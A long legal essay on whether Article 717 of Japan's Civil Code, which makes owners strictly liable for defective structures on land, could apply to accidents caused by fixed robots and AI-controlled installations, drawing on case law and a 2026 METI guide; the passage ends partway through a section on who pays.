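# Article 717 of Japan's Civil Code as a model for liability in robot and AI accidents

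## What Article 717 says and where it sits in Japanese accident law

Article 717 of Japan's Civil Code covers harm that a defective building, wall or other structure on land causes to other people. It belongs to the Code's chapter on torts, which are civil wrongs that require compensation even without a contract between the parties. Most of that chapter bases liability on negligence. Article 717 instead makes the person in actual control of the structure pay unless that person took proper care, in which case the owner must pay, even if the owner was also careful. The article dates from 1896, and its drafters had leased houses, roof tiles and embankments in mind. Japanese lawyers now also cite it when discussing accidents involving robots and artificial intelligence (AI), because the owner's liability does not depend on anyone's negligence.

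### The wall and the passer-by

Suppose a landlord leases a whole building to a shopkeeper, and part of the outer wall falls on a passer-by. The shopkeeper, who has actual control of the building, is its possessor, and the landlord, who holds title to it, is its owner. In the government's English translation, Japanese Law Translation's *Civil Code (Part I, Part II and Part III)*, the first paragraph of Article 717 applies where "a defect in the installation or preservation of a structure on land" causes damage. In this example, installation is how the builder put the wall up, and preservation is how it was maintained afterwards. A defect (*kashi*) is, roughly, a lack of the safety that a structure of that type should have.

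The shopkeeper is liable to the passer-by first. If he proves that he took the care necessary to prevent the damage, he owes nothing and the landlord must pay. The landlord has no such defence and must pay if the wall was defective, even if he inspected it every month and found nothing wrong. If the landlord occupies the building himself, he is both possessor and owner, so the order makes no difference.

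The second paragraph applies the same rule to defects in the planting or supporting of bamboo and trees, so it covers a badly staked tree that falls across the pavement. The third gives a party that has paid the victim a right of recourse against anyone else responsible for the cause. If the contractor who built the wall used too few anchors, the shopkeeper or the landlord can pay the passer-by and then claim from the contractor. The shopkeeper has no contract with that contractor. *土地工作物責任における〈第一次的所有者責任・第二次的占有者責任論〉の可能性* (松本, 2008), a study of the article's origins, reports that the principal drafter, Nobushige Hozumi, thought this no obstacle because the claim rests on the contractor's own negligence.

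Under the general rules of tort law, a court may reduce the award if the passer-by was careless too. A claim for an injury also lapses five years after the passer-by learns of the damage and who is liable for it, or twenty years after the tort, whichever comes first.

### What the passer-by would otherwise have to prove

Without Article 717, the passer-by would depend on Article 709, the general rule of fault liability. It makes a person who intentionally or negligently infringes another's rights or legally protected interests pay for the resulting damage. In April 2026, Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry issued a guide to civil liability in the use of AI, *ＡＩ利活用における民事責任の解釈適用に関する手引き* (the METI guide). The guide does not bind courts, but it sets out the elements of an Article 709 claim: negligence, infringement of a protected interest, damage, and a causal link. A defendant is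 negligent if they could have foreseen the harm and breached a duty to avoid it. The level of care required depends on the size of the danger, the importance of the interest at stake, and what can be expected of an ordinary person in the defendant's occupation.

The victim has to prove all of this. *Japan*, Nottage's overview of the country's product liability law, traces the approach to a 1916 judgment on a factory whose sulphuric acid gas had damaged the crops of 36 neighbouring farmers. Japan's highest court held that the farmers had to show both that the harm was foreseeable and that the factory had failed to take feasible measures against it. Courts have since eased the burden of proof in some fields. In medical cases, for instance, they have presumed negligence from certain facts and left the defendant to disprove it.

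For the passer-by the difficulty is plain. If the anchors corroded inside the wall where no inspection would have found them, the wall was unsafe but perhaps nobody was negligent, and a claim under Article 709 fails. Even if somebody was negligent, the repair records are in the landlord's office. Article 717 changes who has to prove what:

| | Article 709 | Article 717, possessor | Article 717, owner |
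|---|---|---|---|
| Damage and causal link | Victim proves | Victim proves | Victim proves |
| Structural defect | Not an element | Victim proves | Victim proves |
| Care or negligence | Victim proves negligence | Possessor proves necessary care | Irrelevant to liability |

松本 notes that courts do not readily accept the possessor's defence, and that some writers therefore call the possessor's liability "intermediate" between fault liability and strict liability. The owner's liability is strict, meaning that it does not depend on negligence, though strict liability may still depend on a defect. A victim does not always have to sue the possessor and lose before claiming from the owner. *土地工作物責任の一考察* (其木提, 1997), a survey of judgments on the possessor's liability, includes a case about water leaking from an upper floor in which the court let the victim claim directly from the owner because the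 possessor had not been negligent.

Article 717 sits alongside related rules, and more than one can apply to a single accident. Under Article 715, an employer is liable for harm that its employees cause in the course of its business. The text excuses an employer that chose and supervised its staff with care, but Nottage reports that courts almost never accept this excuse, so the employer's liability is in effect strict once the victim proves the employee's negligence. Article 718 makes the keeper of an animal liable unless the keeper managed it with the care that its kind and nature call for. It does not make an owner liable when the keeper is excused, as Article 717 does with a landlord when the tenant is excused.

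The Product Liability Act of 1994 imposes strict liability on manufacturers and importers for defective products. It covers only movable things. According to the METI guide, this means software by itself is outside the Act, but software inside a machine can give rise to liability. Article 2 of the State Redress Act of 1947, the public counterpart of Article 717, makes the state or another public body liable for defects in public facilities such as roads.

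### How the possessor came to be first and the owner second

The order of liability is a compromise. *Tort law in Japan* (Matsumoto, 2015) recounts that Japan promulgated an earlier civil code in 1890, but the Diet postponed it and it never came into force. The French jurist Gustave Boissonade had drafted its tort provisions, including an article on buildings that made only the owner liable. That article was modelled on Article 1386 of the French Civil Code, which made owners liable when a building collapsed because of poor upkeep or faulty construction. Boissonade accepted that a tenant could be responsible, but thought this would be rare because major repairs were not the tenant's job.

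Hozumi's draft for the new Code reversed this and made only the possessor liable. He argued mainly that this would do the most to prevent accidents, because the possessor is on the spot and can deal with a loose tile before it falls. His fellow drafter Kenjirō Ume added that a victim may find it hard to prove who owns a building.

In the drafting committee, Shirō Isobe led the opposition. He described a tenant who had repeatedly asked for repairs and would now have to pay for the landlord's neglect. He also pointed out that many Japanese tenants were poor, so a right to sue them would mostly be of little practical use. Hozumi admitted that he had not thought much about who was rich or poor. Another member, Kuniomi Yokota, thought it harsh to make someone who already paid rent pay for the damage as well, when the owner had the greatest stake in the property.

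A third drafter, Masaakira Tomii, then proposed that the possessor should be liable first, and the owner if the possessor had taken care or had no money. He admitted that this was partly tactical, because the owner-liability side seemed to be winning, but he also cited the protection of victims. Hozumi objected that making the owner liable when the possessor had no money would force a blameless owner to pay for a tenant's carelessness. Isobe conceded that a landlord cannot be the guarantor of a tenant's solvency, but he wanted tenants to escape liability simply by telling the landlord about the defect. The text brought to the next meeting is the present Article 717. Hozumi explained that under it a tenant should prop up whatever was about to fall and then give notice. Nobody objected, though 其木提 argues that the two sides still disagreed about what a tenant had to do.

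Lawyers today usually justify the article by the danger of the thing. Nottage calls this theory "responsibility for risks" (*kiken sekinin*), under which whoever owns especially hazardous facilities should bear the losses from their use, because that distributes the losses fairly. 前田 (2022), in *不法行為法における責任原理の多元性の意義とその関係性の検討（2）*, goes further and treats liability for danger as a separate principle of Japanese tort law, alongside fault. The related idea that whoever benefits from a thing should also bear its costs is close to Yokota's remark about the owner's stake. Isobe's worry about poor tenants is a reason to have someone in reserve who can pay.

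Ume explained the owner's liability differently in his textbook. He wrote that the owner pays because he was at fault in building on weak foundations or letting the house decay. This explains the liability of an owner who built the house, but not of one who bought it with a hidden flaw. Yokota had raised the case of such a buyer in the committee, and the article makes no exception for it, so the danger theory fits the article better.

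Both 松本 and 其木提 describe the Japanese order of liability as without parallel abroad. Section 836 of the German civil code also makes the possessor liable and allows a defence of due care, but "possessor" there means someone who possesses as owner, which normally includes the landlord. A tenant who has taken over the upkeep can be liable too, alongside the landlord and for the whole amount. Possessor and owner can also be liable at the same time in English law, according to 其木提, but not on the traditional reading of Article 717.

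The passer-by recovers from the shopkeeper, as possessor, if the shopkeeper was careless, and otherwise from the landlord, as owner. This leaves an odd gap when a careless shopkeeper has no money, because the passer-by may then recover nothing under Article 717, the result Isobe feared. 松本 observes that the text never expressly frees the owner when the possessor is liable, and explores a reading that would make the owner liable first.

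Courts have instead treated some owners as possessors. This began with a 1956 Supreme Court judgment on the electrocution of a workman in a building that the Japanese state had rented and handed over to the occupation forces. The Court held that "possessor" includes an indirect possessor, someone who holds a thing through another person, as a landlord does through a tenant. In many of the 49 cases from 1916 to 1994 that 其木提 collected, a landlord or a building firm's client was liable first, as a possessor, typically because it still managed the structure or had the power to repair it. This is only a partial fix, because an owner who is liable as a possessor can plead due care like any other possessor.

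### Accidents that no person decided on

Negligence is a judgement about what somebody did or failed to do. The METI guide identifies this as the main difficulty with autonomous systems, because when no person is judging or acting at the moment of the harm, it is unclear whose conduct a court should assess. For AI that takes over a human decision, the guide proposes examining earlier conduct, borrowing from Supreme Court rulings on cash machines that paid out to thieves. In those cases, the question was whether the bank had set up and managed the whole system with care. A business that uses AI would likewise be negligent if it integrated the system poorly into its work or ran it without reasonable safeguards.

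This will cover many accidents, but a business that did all of that properly is not negligent, even though the victim is hurt. Murata and Ohsawa (2025), in *L’I.A et la responsabilité civile*, a report on Japanese law for an international conference, give the example of a self-driving car that causes an accident without any clear error after its passenger has only told it where to go. They find it hard to call anyone negligent in such a case, and conclude that only liability without fault would make somebody pay. They do not think such cases are the majority. Japanese courts can interpret negligence broadly, and in disputes over pollution and the side effects of drugs, some judgments have supported the view that a defendant need only have foreseen a danger in general terms.

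A victim who claims against an owner under Article 717 does not have to identify a careless person. A landlord pays for the harm done by a fallen wall even without having made any decision about the wall, and the owner of an AI-controlled installation could be liable in the same way. The installation would first have to count as a structure on land. The victim would also have to prove a defect, which Murata and Ohsawa expect to be difficult when nobody can see how the system reached its output.

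## Which robots and AI-controlled installations count as structures on land

Article 717 can apply to a robot only if the robot is a structure on land or part of one. The Code does not define the term, but courts look for human work and attachment to land. Every robot meets the first condition, which mainly excludes natural features such as a boulder on a hillside. Attachment is harder to establish because a robot fixed to a floor or wall is connected to the land, but a mobile robot is not.

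The Supreme Court of Japan once defined "structure on land" in a dispute over an industrial plant that a customer had ordered and then tried to cancel. The case concerned Article 635 of the Code, which at that time restricted cancellation if the contractor's work was a structure on land. The Court took this to mean a work that, in the ordinary view of society, is attached to land and in continuous use. The definition is only a rough guide to the same phrase in Article 717, because Article 635 was meant to avoid the waste of tearing down something already built, while Article 717 deals with danger to other people. A machine could therefore fall under one article but not the other.

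### How courts widened the test

The oldest ruling on machinery is unfavourable to victims. In 1912 the Great Court of Judicature, Japan's highest court until 1947, held that machinery installed in a factory was not a structure on land. Lawyers usually explain the ruling by saying that the machines stood in a building and were not directly attached to the land. On that view, Article 717 does not cover a robot arm, however firmly it is bolted to the factory floor.

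The court also read other parts of tort law narrowly in the period when it made this ruling. Matsumoto recounts that in 1914 it refused compensation for pirated copies of a storyteller's performances because a performance without a fixed melody created no "right". In 1925 it dropped that strict approach and protected the goodwill of an old business. She adds that the Code's compilers expected courts to adjust tort law as society changed.

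The Supreme Court of Japan later took a much broader view of structures, in a case about a gas installation. A high-pressure rubber hose connected gas cylinders along the outer wall of a building to a pipe, which led to a vaporiser that turned liquid gas into vapour. Metal fittings held the pipe to the walls of two buildings and to a steel post set in the ground, and screws held the vaporiser to a concrete base. The hose was fairly easy to remove, but normally stayed in place for one to several years. The lower court had found that all these parts worked as a single unit. The Supreme Court agreed that the whole installation, including the hose, was a structure on land under Article 717(1).

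This is hard to reconcile with a strict reading of the 1912 ruling, since much of the equipment was fixed to buildings and one part came off with a few turns. However, the judgment does not settle whether factory machines count as structures on land, because gas equipment that serves a building is more like the building's plumbing than a lathe is.

The Supreme Court had already widened the test in another way on 23 April 1971, in a case about an accident at a railway level crossing. The Court reasoned that a crossing exists to coordinate train and road traffic, and cannot do so without the safety equipment its location requires. It therefore judged the track and its safety equipment together, so a track that lacks required equipment has a structural defect.

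A robot cell in a factory typically consists of an arm, a fence, a gate switch and sensors that stop the arm when somebody enters. If the arm is a structure on land, a court following the 1971 decision would assess these parts together. A missing sensor could then make the cell defective even though the arm moved as its builders intended.

The decision might also help a victim hit by a mobile robot in a warehouse. The warehouse is a structure on land, although the robot is not. If the robots' route crosses a footpath without a gate or warning light, the victim could argue that the warehouse lacks necessary safety equipment. This inference is bold, because a railway track has no purpose apart from the trains that run on it, whereas many warehouses are older than the robots inside them, and their owners may have had no say in bringing the robots in.

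### The exchange in METI's study group

Fixed robots came up during a discussion of a mobile robot on 3 December 2025, at the third meeting of the study group that prepared the METI guide. METI's slides for the meeting, *第3回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 事務局説明資料* (2025), describe a self-driving warehouse cart that weighs 300 kilograms, can carry another 500 and moves at up to 1.2 metres per second, about walking pace. In one version of the scenario, the cart injures an employee of the logistics company that uses it. According to one slide, the company owes this employee a duty of safety under the employment contract, which includes assessing the risks before bringing the cart in.

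The minutes, METI's *第3回 AI利活用における民事責任の在り方に関する研究会 議事要旨* (2025), record an unnamed member's comment on that slide. The member observed that this robot drove itself, but that an arm fixed to a factory floor could fall under Article 717. The member said it was therefore conceivable that legislation could impose strict liability conditional on a defect.

The single-sentence remark does not specify which machines such a law would cover. The speaker most likely meant mobile robots, because a law for fixed arms would add little if Article 717 already applied to them. In the closing summary, the chair noted that someone had raised the possible application of Article 717 to fixed robots and the like, but did not mention legislation. The minutes show no reply from other members and no discussion of the 1912 ruling. The exchange is evidence that at least one specialist considers the argument open, but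 not that the group agreed with it.

The METI guide, published four months later, does not include this point. It concentrates on Article 709 and the Product Liability Act, as the provisions most likely to matter in disputes over AI, and never mentions Article 717. One passage discusses how far the guide's conclusions about the warehouse cart apply to other robots. Its examples of relevant differences include work in open spaces, users who cannot be expected to maintain the machine, and a resemblance to machines that people used to operate, but not whether the robot is bolted down. The omission is not a rejection, but a factory owner who relied on the guide alone would overlook a possible source of strict liability.

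### Ten machines compared

The table applies the case law to ten machines. "Authority" means a court has ruled on the same kind of thing. The other answers are inferences from the decisions or from the wording of Article 717.

| Machine | Structure on land? | Main reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier at a private railway's level crossing | Yes | It is safety equipment for the track | Authority: the 1971 decision |
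| Lift | Yes | The shaft, rails and motor are built into the building | Inference from the gas judgment |
| Automatic door | Yes | It is fixed to the building and closes an opening in it | Inference from the gas judgment |
| Robotic car park | Yes, at least the frame, hoists and turntables | The machinery is most of the building | Inference from the gas judgment |
| Bolted robot arm | Probably | It is fixed in place for years | Inference from the gas judgment, against the 1912 ruling |
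| Robot on a ceiling rail | Rail yes, carriage probably | The carriage cannot leave the rail or work without it | Inference from the gas judgment |
| Warehouse cart | No | It is attached to nothing | Inference from the wording |
| Delivery robot | No | It is attached to nothing and crosses other people's land | Inference from the wording |
| Drone | No, though its landing station may be | It is attached to nothing | Inference from the wording |
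| Chatbot | No | There is no physical thing on the land | Inference from the wording |

The bolted arm matters most in practice, and lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether Article 717 covers it. Like the vaporiser, it is a heavy device screwed to concrete that works as one unit with the pipes or cables around it. The danger theory also supports coverage, since an arm that can crush a worker is at least as dangerous as a loose roof tile. The arguments against coverage are that the factory's owner can replace the arm without altering the building, and that the 1912 ruling is directly about factory machinery. The better view is that Article 717 covers the arm, though an owner cannot be sure until a court decides such a case. The Supreme Court later considered how things are fixed and how they work together, and both factors favour covering a bolted arm.

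How long the arm stays in place should also matter. The removable gas hose counted as a structure partly because it stayed connected for a year or more. Some factories clamp a small arm to a trolley and wheel it to a different bench every few days. That arm is fixed while it works, but it is hardly in continuous use at one place, so it is closer to a power tool. A machine that stays put only because it is heavy is also closer to a power tool, although its owner would have more trouble calling it movable after laying a foundation for it and wiring it into the building.

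A robot on a ceiling rail can travel the length of a hospital ward or a production hall, so it is mobile in the everyday sense. But it is closer to a lift car than to a train, which nobody would call a structure on land merely because its track is one. A lift car also runs on rails, but it never leaves the building and is useless anywhere else, and it would be strange to judge the lift's safety without considering the car.

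Robotic car parks show the limit of this reasoning. In some, hoists and conveyors move the cars, and all of the machinery is fixed. In others, low wheeled robots slide under a car, lift it and drive it to a space. These robots may work only in that car park and be controlled by its central computer, so they are functionally part of the unit. But they are not attached to anything, whereas even the gas hose was physically connected to the pipe. A court that counted them as part of the structure would be dropping the requirement of attachment, and the same argument would then cover many warehouse carts.

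### Control software and remote servers

If a lift moves off with its doors open, the fault may lie in its program. A program alone is not attached to land, so it cannot be a structure, but it can be part of one. The gas judgment included a detachable hose because the installation worked as a unit, and the level-crossing decision included signals and barriers because the crossing could not function without them. A lift cannot function without its program either. When the program is stored in a controller in the machine room, there is a strong inference that it is part of the structure, although no decision discussed here was about software.

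The program may run in a data centre hundreds of kilometres away. The METI guide addresses this problem for product liability with a version of the warehouse cart that has a touch panel and a language model for diagnosing faults. After an overheating alert, the model recommends disabling a safeguard. The guide treats the model's error as a possible product defect in the cart, even if the model runs on a server or a separate computer, because the manufacturer supplies the two as one system to help customers use the cart safely and the answers appear on a panel built into the machine. The METI minutes contain a similar argument that if a robot was designed to rely on a function, users expect the whole of it to be safe.

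This is close to the reasoning in the gas and level-crossing cases, and a court could apply it to Article 717. A lift that takes every movement command from its maker's server would then include the software on that server. This extension is not automatic, because product liability falls on the manufacturer, which in the guide's example chose the model and connected it to the cart, while Article 717 would make a building's possessor or owner liable for a program that neither can inspect or change. Lack of control does not by itself rule out liability, since an owner is already liable for corrosion hidden inside a wall, but the wall is at least the owner's property and on the owner's land. In both Supreme Court cases, the equipment was at the site or should have been.

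If courts accept remote software as part of a structure, they will need some limit. They could ask whether the installation was designed to depend on that particular service for its basic operation. The lift's command server would meet this test, but a public weather forecast used to control an office block's shutters would not, because the forecaster serves everyone and has no connection with the building.

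A court could often avoid the question by looking at the equipment on site. A lift that obeys a command to move with its doors open lacks an interlock, which should block such a command whatever its source. The lift is therefore unsafe even if the server is not part of it. Similarly, the METI guide states that a failure to stop employees from disabling the cart's safeguard may itself be a product defect. This approach would not help a victim if no device in the building could detect that the command was harmful. The outcome would then depend on the server's status.

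### Public facilities

Article 2 of the State Redress Act often governs liability for public infrastructure. Lawyers generally understand the public facilities it covers as things that the state or another public body provides for a public purpose. AI-controlled traffic lights on a city street or a floodgate that a prefecture operates by computer would normally come under Article 2. So would a robotic car park that a city runs for the public, whereas an identical car park at a shopping centre would come under Article 717.

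Article 2 of the State Redress Act can cover robots that Article 717 does not, because a public facility need not be attached to land. Lawyers generally accept that the term includes movable things in public use, so a wheeled robot that guides visitors around a city hall could qualify. The same robot in a private office building would be outside Article 717. Under Article 2, the public body is also liable whether or not a possessor took care.

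Article 2 does not cover all publicly owned property, since a public body may hold property that serves no public purpose, such as a building it lets to a private business. The state can also fall under Article 717. In the 1956 judgment on the workman's electrocution, the Supreme Court treated the state as an indirect possessor under that article. At a level crossing, Article 717 can apply to a private railway's track and barrier while Article 2 applies to the city road that leads up to them.

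## When a self-directing machine is defective

Even against an owner, the victim must prove a structural defect. Whether a structure lacks ordinary safety depends on its nature, where it stands and how people use it. One evening in May 1971, a man drove off an unfinished quay in Kitakyushu and died in the sea. No part of the quay had broken, but two paved roads led onto it from the public highway, people sometimes fished there at night, and there was no sign barring entry and no warning of the drop. The Supreme Court set aside a judgment against the man's family and sent the case back. Similarly, a robot arm that swings at full speed may be safe behind a locked fence but unsafe in a corridor open to visitors.

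Complying with safety regulations does not prove that a machine is free of defects. *工作物・製造物責任と労災民事賠償* (大場, 1996), a study of liability for accidents at work, notes that the Supreme Court treated the official equipment standard in the 1971 level-crossing case as a bare minimum, so a crossing could meet it and still be defective. A structure that falls below such a minimum is automatically defective, as when a work platform two metres up has a handrail lower than 90 centimetres. Courts have sometimes been more lenient with manufacturers. The METI guide cites a 2007 judgment presuming that a child seat that met the Japanese industrial standard was not defective in how it held the child. 大場 rejects even a presumption of this kind, because standards lag behind technology and often contain policy compromises.

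### A condition or a breach of duty

Lawyers disagree about what a defect is. *国家賠償法2条と社会基盤施設の安全性に関する考察* (本城 and 北原, 2006) summarises several theories about Article 2 of the State Redress Act, which also uses the word *kashi*. On the prevailing "objective" view, a defect is a condition of the thing itself, whether or not anyone breached a duty. On the "subjective" view, it depends on the manager's conduct, and an eclectic view combines the two. A fourth theory defines a defect as a breach of the duty to avoid harm, taking into account how dangerous the thing is and how serious the harm is. These theories are relevant to Article 717 because the two provisions share a history. According to 松尾's *公の営造物の瑕疵についての国家賠償*, courts before the war applied Article 717 to public structures, including playground equipment at a primary school in Tokushima in 1916.

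The leading judgment on public roads favours the objective view. A rock a metre long fell from a slope above National Route 56 and killed a passenger in a truck. The road's managers had sent out patrols and put up a sign warning of falling rocks. The Supreme Court held, in a judgment of 20 August 1970 excerpted in a digest from Japan's land and transport ministry, that a defect is a lack of ordinary safety and that liability does not require negligence. 西埜 defends this reading in *国家賠償法二条の瑕疵概念における「通常」性について* and argues that it does not make liability limitless, because the word "ordinary" limits it.

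In practice, 大場 observes, courts still find no defect if the danger was unforeseeable or unavoidable. A Supreme Court judgment of 12 July 2013 shows how this works under Article 717 itself. The manager of a stationery shop had worked from 1970 to 2002 in a building under a railway, where passing trains shook dust from asbestos sprayed on the walls. He developed mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, and his heirs sued the building's owner. The Osaka High Court held that an objectively intolerable danger is a defect even if nobody could have foreseen or avoided it. The Supreme Court overturned this ruling. Because scientific knowledge, public awareness and regulation had all changed over those years, the lower court first had to establish when people came to regard such a building as lacking ordinary safety, and then decide whether exposure after that date had caused the illness.

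The dispute matters more for AI than for walls. A wall with corroded anchors is unsafe the whole time, whether or not it falls, while a robot may make thousands of safe movements and then one dangerous one. METI's slides for the study group give the example of a robot that had run reliably for a long time and then drove into a closed door. The door was usually open, and the AI had marked the way as passable on its map.

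On the objective view, the victim has to present the output that caused the accident as a symptom of a lasting condition, for example that the system will drive into a door whenever its map is out of date. If a defect is instead a breach of duty, liability depends on what somebody should have done, such as testing the system with the door shut. That comes close to negligence, so the objective view fits the owner's strict liability better.

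Foreseeability remains a difficulty, because nobody can predict every output of a learning system. 大谷, a practising lawyer, writes in *地すべりによる損害と法的責任* that it is enough for the kind of harm to be foreseeable. If so, an owner could not escape liability by showing that nobody expected the robot to hit that particular door that day. One member of METI's study group drew a similar line, according to its minutes, between the general unpredictability of AI, which is obvious, and a more extreme kind. After the asbestos judgment, Article 717 might still not cover a type of failure that nobody had ever recognised.

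### Two yardsticks from product liability

The METI guide discusses two ways to judge whether an autonomous product is safe enough. Both concern product defects under the Product Liability Act, so applying them to structures extends them beyond that Act. 大場 gives some support for doing so, describing defects in products and defects in structures as almost the same concept apart from their timing.

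A court could use the overall accident rate as one test of a defect, comparing injuries per operating hour with the figures for similar work done without the robot, either across the industry or at the same site before the robot arrived. A member of the study group favoured this approach because AI behaves probabilistically. The member argued that if a system is safe over the long run, one accident that a human would not have had should not by itself make it defective, because that would discourage developers. However, warehouse robots are too new to have produced enough data. The test is also open to objection in principle, because users expect a machine to be safe in the situation they are actually in, and a low accident rate does not help someone the machine hits in broad daylight.

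The other test is whether a competent human would have avoided the accident. Some scholars demand that self-driving cars drive more safely than the average motorist, and a court could use the car's data recorder to compare reaction times. This test is closer to how people usually judge accidents, but it is harder to apply to a machine that was never meant to have a driver. The guide suggests a forklift as the nearest comparison for a warehouse robot, but the two are built differently and their users take different precautions. The test also counts every mistake a competent human would not have made against a machine, even if the machine prevents many more accidents than it causes.

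The guide therefore treats both as evidence but neither as decisive. It adds the factors courts already consider for industrial products, such as the machine's usefulness, its foreseeable uses, the state of technology at delivery and the user's ability to prevent harm. The court then mainly asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the accident. If the maker and the user agreed on a design after the user's risk assessment, the court should be reluctant to require a much more expensive one. This approach is sensible but leaves a lot to the judge, and a maker could not easily predict the result from its accident figures alone.

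### Three collisions in a warehouse

The guide applies this to its example of a 300-kilogram warehouse cart, which manufacturer M sells to logistics company N. In each of three variants, the cart hits N's employee V.

In the first example, V walks into the cart's path from the side, and the cart fails to stop in time because a bug makes it underestimate its stopping distance under certain conditions. A fall in the warehouse's accident rate since the cart arrived would count in M's favour, but a forklift driver could probably have seen V and stopped. According to the guide, the cart probably has a design defect, because a version without the bug was possible and the function is basic to safety. N could hardly have planned for the bug, so N is not at fault. The guide adds that not every bug is a defect, since complex software always contains bugs.

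In the second variant, dirt on the cart has made its sensors less sensitive. M had warned N that this could happen and explained how to clean them, but N neglected the maintenance, and the cart detects V too late. Comparing the cart with a human driver helps little here, because a court would have to imagine someone driving a forklift with a dirty windscreen. M should have foreseen some neglect and included a safeguard, such as an alert when sensor sensitivity drops. If the cart had one, a defect is unlikely according to the guide, and N may be liable for failing to protect its employee.

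In the third and hardest collision case, V is hurrying to deal with a problem while carrying a huge stepladder sideways on one shoulder. The image recognition does not identify this shape as a person, so the cart neither sounds a warning nor slows down. When V steps in front of it, the basic emergency stop works, but too late. M had told N that the system was less accurate with unusual shapes. According to the guide, a design defect is unlikely if M made reasonable efforts to improve and test the system, because such shapes are difficult to recognize and the emergency stop provided a backup. A forklift driver might not have avoided V either. N may be at fault for leaving the cart running during the disruption.

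### The same failures in a fixed arm

Suppose that V instead works beside a robot arm bolted to the floor, and that a court accepts the arm as a structure on land. No court has decided such a case, so the analysis below applies the principles above.

The bug leads to the same result. An arm that cannot stop before it reaches someone lacks ordinary safety, so it is defective even though N had no means of finding the error. N's care matters only later, in deciding who pays.

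The dirty sensor leads to a different result. Under the Product Liability Act, N's neglect helps M, because the guide divides the machine's risks between maker and user. Article 717 does not divide them this way. A scanner too dirty to detect people has a defect in preservation, like an anchor left to rust, and M's excellent instructions do not make the arm any safer. A court that borrows the guide's test should therefore leave out the parts that treat the user's control of the site as a reason to find no defect.

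A court could decide the stepladder case either way, depending on the arm. A cart has to share the floor with people, so a fence would defeat its purpose. Most arms can stand behind a fence with a gate that cuts the power, so a court could find that a cell relying on image recognition alone lacks necessary safety equipment. But some arms hand parts directly to a worker, and a fence would make them useless. If such an arm moved slowly and had a working emergency stop, the guide's reasoning would also apply to it, and V would probably fail to prove a defect.

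### Updates, missed updates and learning

Under the Product Liability Act, a manufacturer is liable only if the product was defective when the manufacturer delivered it. If it becomes defective later, the victim has to rely on ordinary tort law. Yamada, Komori and colleagues (2026), in *Japan Trends and Developments*, cite a series of deaths from gas water heaters that third parties had modified after delivery. A court held the manufacturer liable under ordinary tort law.

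This rule fits badly with software that changes after the sale. In another of the guide's scenarios, M delivers a sound cart and later installs an update containing the stopping-distance bug. The study group disagreed about whether this can be a product defect. One view is that it can be only if the problem that made an update necessary already existed at delivery, because the Act refers to delivery and lawyers give that word the same meaning as in the Civil Code. The other view is that when both sides expect updates from the start, a court can consider the product as it stood after the latest update, because M still manages the software and each update in effect delivers new internal workings. The chair supported holding a manufacturer liable for its own updates but acknowledged the doubts about the Act's present wording.

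A manufacturer's failure to issue a necessary update is an even harder case. The guide treats it as a matter for Article 709, but also records a bolder suggestion that delivery continues for as long as the manufacturer keeps updating the robot. On that view, a manufacturer that ignored a known statistical danger would be liable without proof of negligence, while one that updated diligently could argue that the science of the time could not have revealed the problem. The Act already contains this defence, but no court has yet accepted it.

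Article 717 avoids most of this difficulty because it covers preservation as well as installation. 大場 identifies this as the main difference between the two kinds of defect. If an update makes a fixed arm dangerous, the arm is defective from then on, even if M sent the update overnight and N knew nothing about it. This holds whether or not rewriting software counts as "preservation", because an update either maintains the arm or installs something new in it, and the article covers both.

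For missed updates, the asbestos judgment is the best guide. The shop's walls became defective without changing, because what people knew about them changed. An arm could likewise become defective if its maker discovers and corrects a flaw but N leaves the old software running. The victim would have to show when the flaw became known and that the accident happened afterwards. An old arm does not lack ordinary safety merely because a newer version is safer, so a missed update should count only if it corrects a known danger.

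A machine that learns in use may change gradually, without any single identifiable event. METI's slides suggested that if continued learning had altered the AI's character, this might count against finding a product defect, presumably because the manufacturer had delivered something different. That argument is weak under Article 717, because a robot arm that has learned a dangerous shortcut is unsafe at the time of the accident, even if it was safe when delivered.

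### Proving the defect

In product liability cases, courts have made it easier for victims to prove a defect by inferring it from the accident. The METI guide cites judgments of the Sendai High Court in 2010 and the Tokyo High Court in 2013 under which the victim need only show that they used the product normally and that something abnormal happened and caused harm. The victim does not have to explain the mechanism. This reasoning does not depend on the product being movable, so a court could apply it to a fixed robot, though these judgments do not establish that it would.

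Normal use is fairly easy to show for an autonomous machine. It means running the machine where and how its maker specified, without any important departure. An abnormality is harder to show. A television that catches fire has obviously malfunctioned, but a robot that swerves may be avoiding an obstacle as its designers intended. According to the guide, courts can be expected to recognise an abnormality when a machine suddenly moves dangerously for no apparent reason. If several things in the surroundings could explain the movement, the victim may have to prove that it departed from the design.

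A member of the study group doubted whether the inference would work. It assumes that a person controls the thing, so that an unexpected event under normal use points to a fault in it. That assumption weakens when the machine chooses its own movements. The objection is much stronger for an arm that plans a new route each time than for one that repeats a programmed path, where any departure is plainly abnormal.

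The victim will then need the machine's logs, sensor recordings and risk assessment, which the maker or user usually holds. A court can order a party to produce documents and may accept the victim's account of their contents if the party refuses, although trade secrets can be a ground for refusal. In a 1994 case about a barrage on the Nagara River, the Gifu District Court went further and held that the defendant, which had the safety data, first had to show adequate grounds for considering the structure safe. According to the guide, such rulings do not transfer automatically to AI. But that case was about the safety of a large fixed structure, so it is a closer parallel for Article 717 than for most AI disputes.

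Even when a victim proves a defect, it may be unclear whether the defect caused the injury. The guide gives the example of an inspection system that should detect 90% of foreign objects but detects only 70%, and misses one that injures somebody. A system that met the standard would also have missed some objects, so it might not have caught this one. A court could combine these figures with other evidence to reach the high probability of causation that Japanese law requires. In litigation over Minamata disease, a form of mercury poisoning, some courts instead awarded damages in proportion to the probability of causation; the Osaka District Court used four levels from 15% to 40%. According to the guide, such awards are likely to remain exceptional, so a worker injured by a robot arm with substandard image recognition could lose even after proving the defect.

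## Who would pay, and should the rule be extended to mobile robots

Suppose a victim can prove both the defect and the causal link. A buyer from another company is visiting a factory when a robot arm bolted to the floor swings too far and crushes her shoulder, causing her ¥30 million in losses. A bug in the control program caused the accident, and no inspection at the factory would have revealed it. The court accepts that the arm is a structure on land.

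### Following the ¥30 million

If the factory company owns the arm, it is both possessor and owner, and it must pay the ¥30 million even if it proves that its fences, training and inspections were faultless. That proof excuses it only as possessor, and it is then liable as owner. The defence of due care therefore helps a possessor only when someone else owns the structure.

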